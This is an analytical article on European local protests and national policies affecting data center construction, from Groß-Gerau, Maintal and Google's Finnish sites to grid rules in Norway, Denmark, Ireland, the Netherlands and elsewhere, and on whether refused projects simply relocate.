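Groß-Gerau is the clearest recent case of a town stopping a data center by itself. Vantage had the land and apparently the money, and the reported debate was about tax, buildings and heat rather than a missing grid connection. The decision came months before the European campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it.

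### What other towns near Frankfurt did

In Maintal, on the other side of Frankfurt, the effects of the power shortage and the protests are much harder to separate. The American company EdgeConneX wanted to build a data center there for about €1 billion but could not get a grid connection until 2037, so it planned a 170 MW gas plant with eight engines a few hundred meters from homes.

EdgeConneX shelved a planned gas plant after local opposition and is now looking for another source of power, according to Dr. Web's *170 Megawatt Gas*. Two residents studied the planning documents, made their own calculations and, with the environmental group BUND, sent the regional authority a 25-page submission. About 200 people came to a public meeting, and the local FDP group, normally friendly to business, rejected a gas plant in the middle of town.

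EdgeConneX proposed a gas plant to power its data center because the grid was full, and the town's opposition to the plant then left the project without a power supply. Neither obstacle would have stopped the project alone, since the company might have built the plant if the town had not protested. The data center is on hold and could return if the company finds a cleaner power supply.

Other projects in the region are going ahead. Amazon's data center in nearby Bischofsheim is unaffected. Gießen, north of Frankfurt, cleared the way in August for its first data center, on a six-hectare site next to a new business park, according to ntv's *Erstes Rechenzentrum Gießens darf gebaut werden* (2026).

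One of Europe's largest data centers is planned for a former US Army base in Nierstein, roughly 15 km from Groß-Gerau across the Rhine. In November, workers were moving lizards and putting up nest boxes before construction, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nistkästen und Schuttzäune* (2026). Nothing suggests that this project replaces the one in Groß-Gerau. But a site in Nierstein would suit a cloud company that wants servers near Frankfurt almost as well, so one town's refusal makes little difference to the region's total.

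### Google's stopped sites

Google has had work stopped in two countries this autumn, both times because of missing paperwork. In Finland, work at Muhos and Kajaani was temporarily halted after forest clearing began there illegally, before the environmental impact assessments were complete.

Environmental law caused the halt more than protest did, since the first large demonstrations in Helsinki came later. The demonstrations may still affect what happens next, because Google has to finish the assessments and officials will now examine them under much closer public attention. A prosecution over the felling could lead to penalties, but whether Google may build depends on the assessments and permits.

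So far, Google does not appear to be retreating from Finland despite the halt. In September, it announced a €13 billion investment in the country, its largest in Europe, according to The Straits Times. Counting that whole sum as "disrupted" would raise STL Partners' European total by more than a third, although Google has not cancelled anything. Finland's main business federation counts about 160 data center projects in planning and 31 under construction, so two stopped sites are a small part of the Finnish boom.

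Jan-Willem van Putten, co-founder of the School for Moral Ambition, wants Europe to build more data centers but regards Google's conduct as a warning. He said that a company should obviously not do anything illegal in such a project, and should then think about how people nearby could benefit more, according to ERR's *Euroopas kasvab vastuseis andmekeskuste rajamisele*.

Google halted its project near Charleroi, Belgium, after months of legal disputes. The ruling on its planning permission may have more effect than a demonstration could, but a company can usually correct a faulty permit and start again.

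It is less clear why a very large project in Zistersdorf, northeast of Vienna, ended in early November. Georg Ecker, a Green member of the regional parliament, said many people had put pressure on those responsible, both publicly and behind the scenes, according to APA-OTS's *Grüne sehen sich in Aus für Riesen-Rechenzentrum in Zistersdorf bestätigt* (2026). He also argued that the 13-hectare site included good farmland that regional planning law protects. Ecker's party had opposed the project, so it has an interest in claiming a victory. A developer with financial problems might also prefer to let protesters take credit for the cancellation.

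### What governments have changed

National rules affect many more projects than a single refusal does. Most recent rules respond mainly to overloaded grids, and some make building easier.

| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Grid operator takes no applications from new data centers | In force until 1 August 2027 | Grid |
| Denmark | Data centers can go to the back of the grid queue | Law passed | Grid |
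| Scotland | No planning approvals for new hyperscale sites | Reported in October | Protest, fear of Irish conditions |
| Ireland | Large new sites must bring their own generation and match 80% of their use with new renewable power | In force | Grid |
| Netherlands | Hyperscale sites allowed only in two northern areas | In force | Protest, land use |
| Amsterdam | No new data centers | Until 2030 | Grid, space |
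| Spain | Data centers must get 80% of their power from renewables | Proposed in August, since reported as approved | Energy and environment |
| Britain | Voluntary covenant with developers | Published in October | Protest |
| Italy | Simpler permits | Decree of February 2026 | Investment |
| Portugal | One joint procedure for grid connections in crowded areas | In force since 2023 | Grid |

**Norway and Denmark.** Both countries restrict access to the grid rather than construction. In Norway a company can still own land and get planning permission, but a new project cannot join the queue for power. STL Partners describes an earlier dispute near Hamar, where TikTok's data center had reserved so much capacity that a defense factory could not expand. The Norwegian government is preparing a licensing scheme that would address this problem by putting defense near the front of the queue.

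Denmark passed its emergency law after a surge in applications. Such a law lets the authorities put others ahead of data centers in the queue for power, without imposing a fixed ban. In the earlier example of a substation with 100 MW to spare, the builder who needs 3 MW for homes could get power before a data center that was still waiting. A data center might still get power quickly where few others want it.

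Protests in both countries probably made it easier for politicians to single out data centers. But when companies ask for more power than the grid can deliver, some customers have to wait, with or without protests.

**Scotland.** The Scottish pause is the closest of these measures to what campaigners demanded. Formosa Deportiva's *Americas data center fight is a preview of whats to come*, a copy of the CNBC report, says Scotland paused planning approvals for new hyperscale data centers after campaigners urged the government to avoid Ireland's "cautionary tale". The article gives no end date or size threshold. Developers have already proposed more than 20 hyperscale sites in Scotland, and a pause that exempted existing applications would leave most of them untouched. Campaigners were still marching to the Scottish Parliament in November, which suggests they did not consider the matter settled.

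**Ireland.** The Irish rules have loosened despite the protests. For several years the grid operator in effect refused new data centers in the Dublin area, and STL Partners expected this to last until possibly 2028. The new connection policy allows large sites if they provide their own generation and enough new renewable power. Friends of the Earth wanted a pause rather than these strict conditions, one of which encourages developers to build gas plants.

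**The Netherlands.** The national limits on hyperscale sites are probably the most lasting result of any European protest against a data center. AlgorithmWatch credits local opposition, including farmers who challenged the environmental damage and nitrogen permits, with stopping Meta's plans in Zeewolde. The government paused new permits for nine months, then restricted hyperscale sites to parts of two provinces.

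The limits apply only to data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of at least 70 MW. A tall building on a smaller plot can therefore use a lot of power without counting as hyperscale.

Amsterdam paused new data centers in 2019, then limited them to certain areas, and in 2023 adopted a policy of refusing them unless they met strict conditions. The city's current halt runs to 2030. It does not cover the Microsoft data center that activists occupied in November, which already had its permit, and the developer avoided the national limits by splitting the project into three buildings. A city cannot easily revoke a valid permit, and trying to do so could mean compensating the developer. The halt therefore protects the grid only from future projects, and construction of the three towers continues.

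Spain's decree would let data centers keep expanding under certain conditions. Developers can meet the 80% requirement by contracting for wind and solar power, which is cheap in Spain, so the rule is likely to affect how they buy electricity more than how much they build.

In July a French parliamentary report recommended a moratorium on non-European companies' data centers, because they could monopolize electricity production. It would affect Google's project in Étrechet but not a site owned by the French AI company Mistral, even if both used the same amount of power. This distinction makes little sense as a way to protect the grid, but more as a way to keep scarce power for European companies. The recommendation has no legal force, and an earlier attempt to pass a moratorium into law failed.

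Britain's Data Centre Covenant exists partly because of local opposition, but it doesn't give local people the right to refuse anything. The government has also shown in Abbots Langley that it will overrule a council. Protesters have improved the terms towns can expect but have so far failed to slow the government down.

Italy has about 40 local committees opposed to data centers, but national policy still favors building them. According to ThinkSet, the government published a strategy for attracting data centers in November 2025 and simplified permits by decree three months later. Protesters at the demonstration in Milan, eight months after the decree, demanded a very different national strategy.

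Portugal has focused on access to the grid. Under a 2023 decree-law, the government can declare an area of high demand, where all companies that want large connections apply through the same procedure. It has declared one around the port of Sines, a popular location for data centers. The procedure shares capacity among investors rather than keeping them away, and makes it harder for the first applicant to take all of it.

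Slaughter and May's *Power and place*, a legal guide to seven countries including Italy, Portugal, Spain and Britain, finds that access to electricity is the greatest constraint on data centers in each.

### Cancelled or only moved

The established hubs are still growing despite full grids, moratoriums and protests. Their data center capacity grew by 18.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, up from 7.2% the year before, according to figures from the property company CBRE in w.media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums*. Frankfurt grew by 23%, to 1.2 GW, and customers across the hubs rented almost twice as much additional capacity as they had the year before.

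Developers are also planning more capacity than before. TechCentral.ie's *European data centres face tighter regulation and limited space* (2026) cites figures from another property company, Cushman & Wakefield, showing that planned and unfinished capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by more than 25% in 2025, to almost 15 GW. But only about 2.5 GW was under construction, and that amount was not rising. The usual explanations are power shortages, limited grid connections and slow permits.

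Protesters could be responsible for some of the slow permits, since officials take longer over a project when hundreds of people object, but they are not the main reason for the gap. The EU would need to add about 3.5 GW a year to triple its capacity in seven years. The 2.5 GW would fall short of that even if all of it were in the EU and developers finished it within a year.

Money also affects whether projects go ahead. CBRE reports that rents rose in the main hubs partly because construction costs more, and Microsoft's reported cancellations in early 2025 were related to its expected demand. A developer that is unsure of demand will more readily give up on a town where it faces opposition. Opposition can also be expensive for developers when it fails to stop a project. Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told CNBC that operators spend a lot before they have their permits, and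 may lose that money if the permits never come.

Much of the growth that the old hubs cannot take seems to be moving elsewhere in Europe. *AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, estimates that grid delays are sending more than half of new AI growth to secondary markets. By its account, developers have already reserved all available German grid connections for more than five years. Companies that leave because of grid constraints would have left without any protests, and a protest may only affect which town they choose next.

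Moving a data center can still reduce the strain it puts on its surroundings. One in northern Sweden, which has cold air and plenty of hydroelectric power, causes less strain than the same building would outside Dublin, where the grid is full. But moving can also just shift the problem to another place. Finland, Norway and Denmark attracted developers because they had spare land and clean electricity, and all three now have protests or restrictions of their own. As more places oppose or restrict data centers, it becomes harder to move a project instead of cancelling it.

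Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of refused European projects to find out how many reappeared elsewhere. Capacity figures will not show the effect of refusals for some time, because most of the buildings that opened in early 2026 got their permits and grid connections years earlier. A project that a council refused this year would probably not have opened before 2028.
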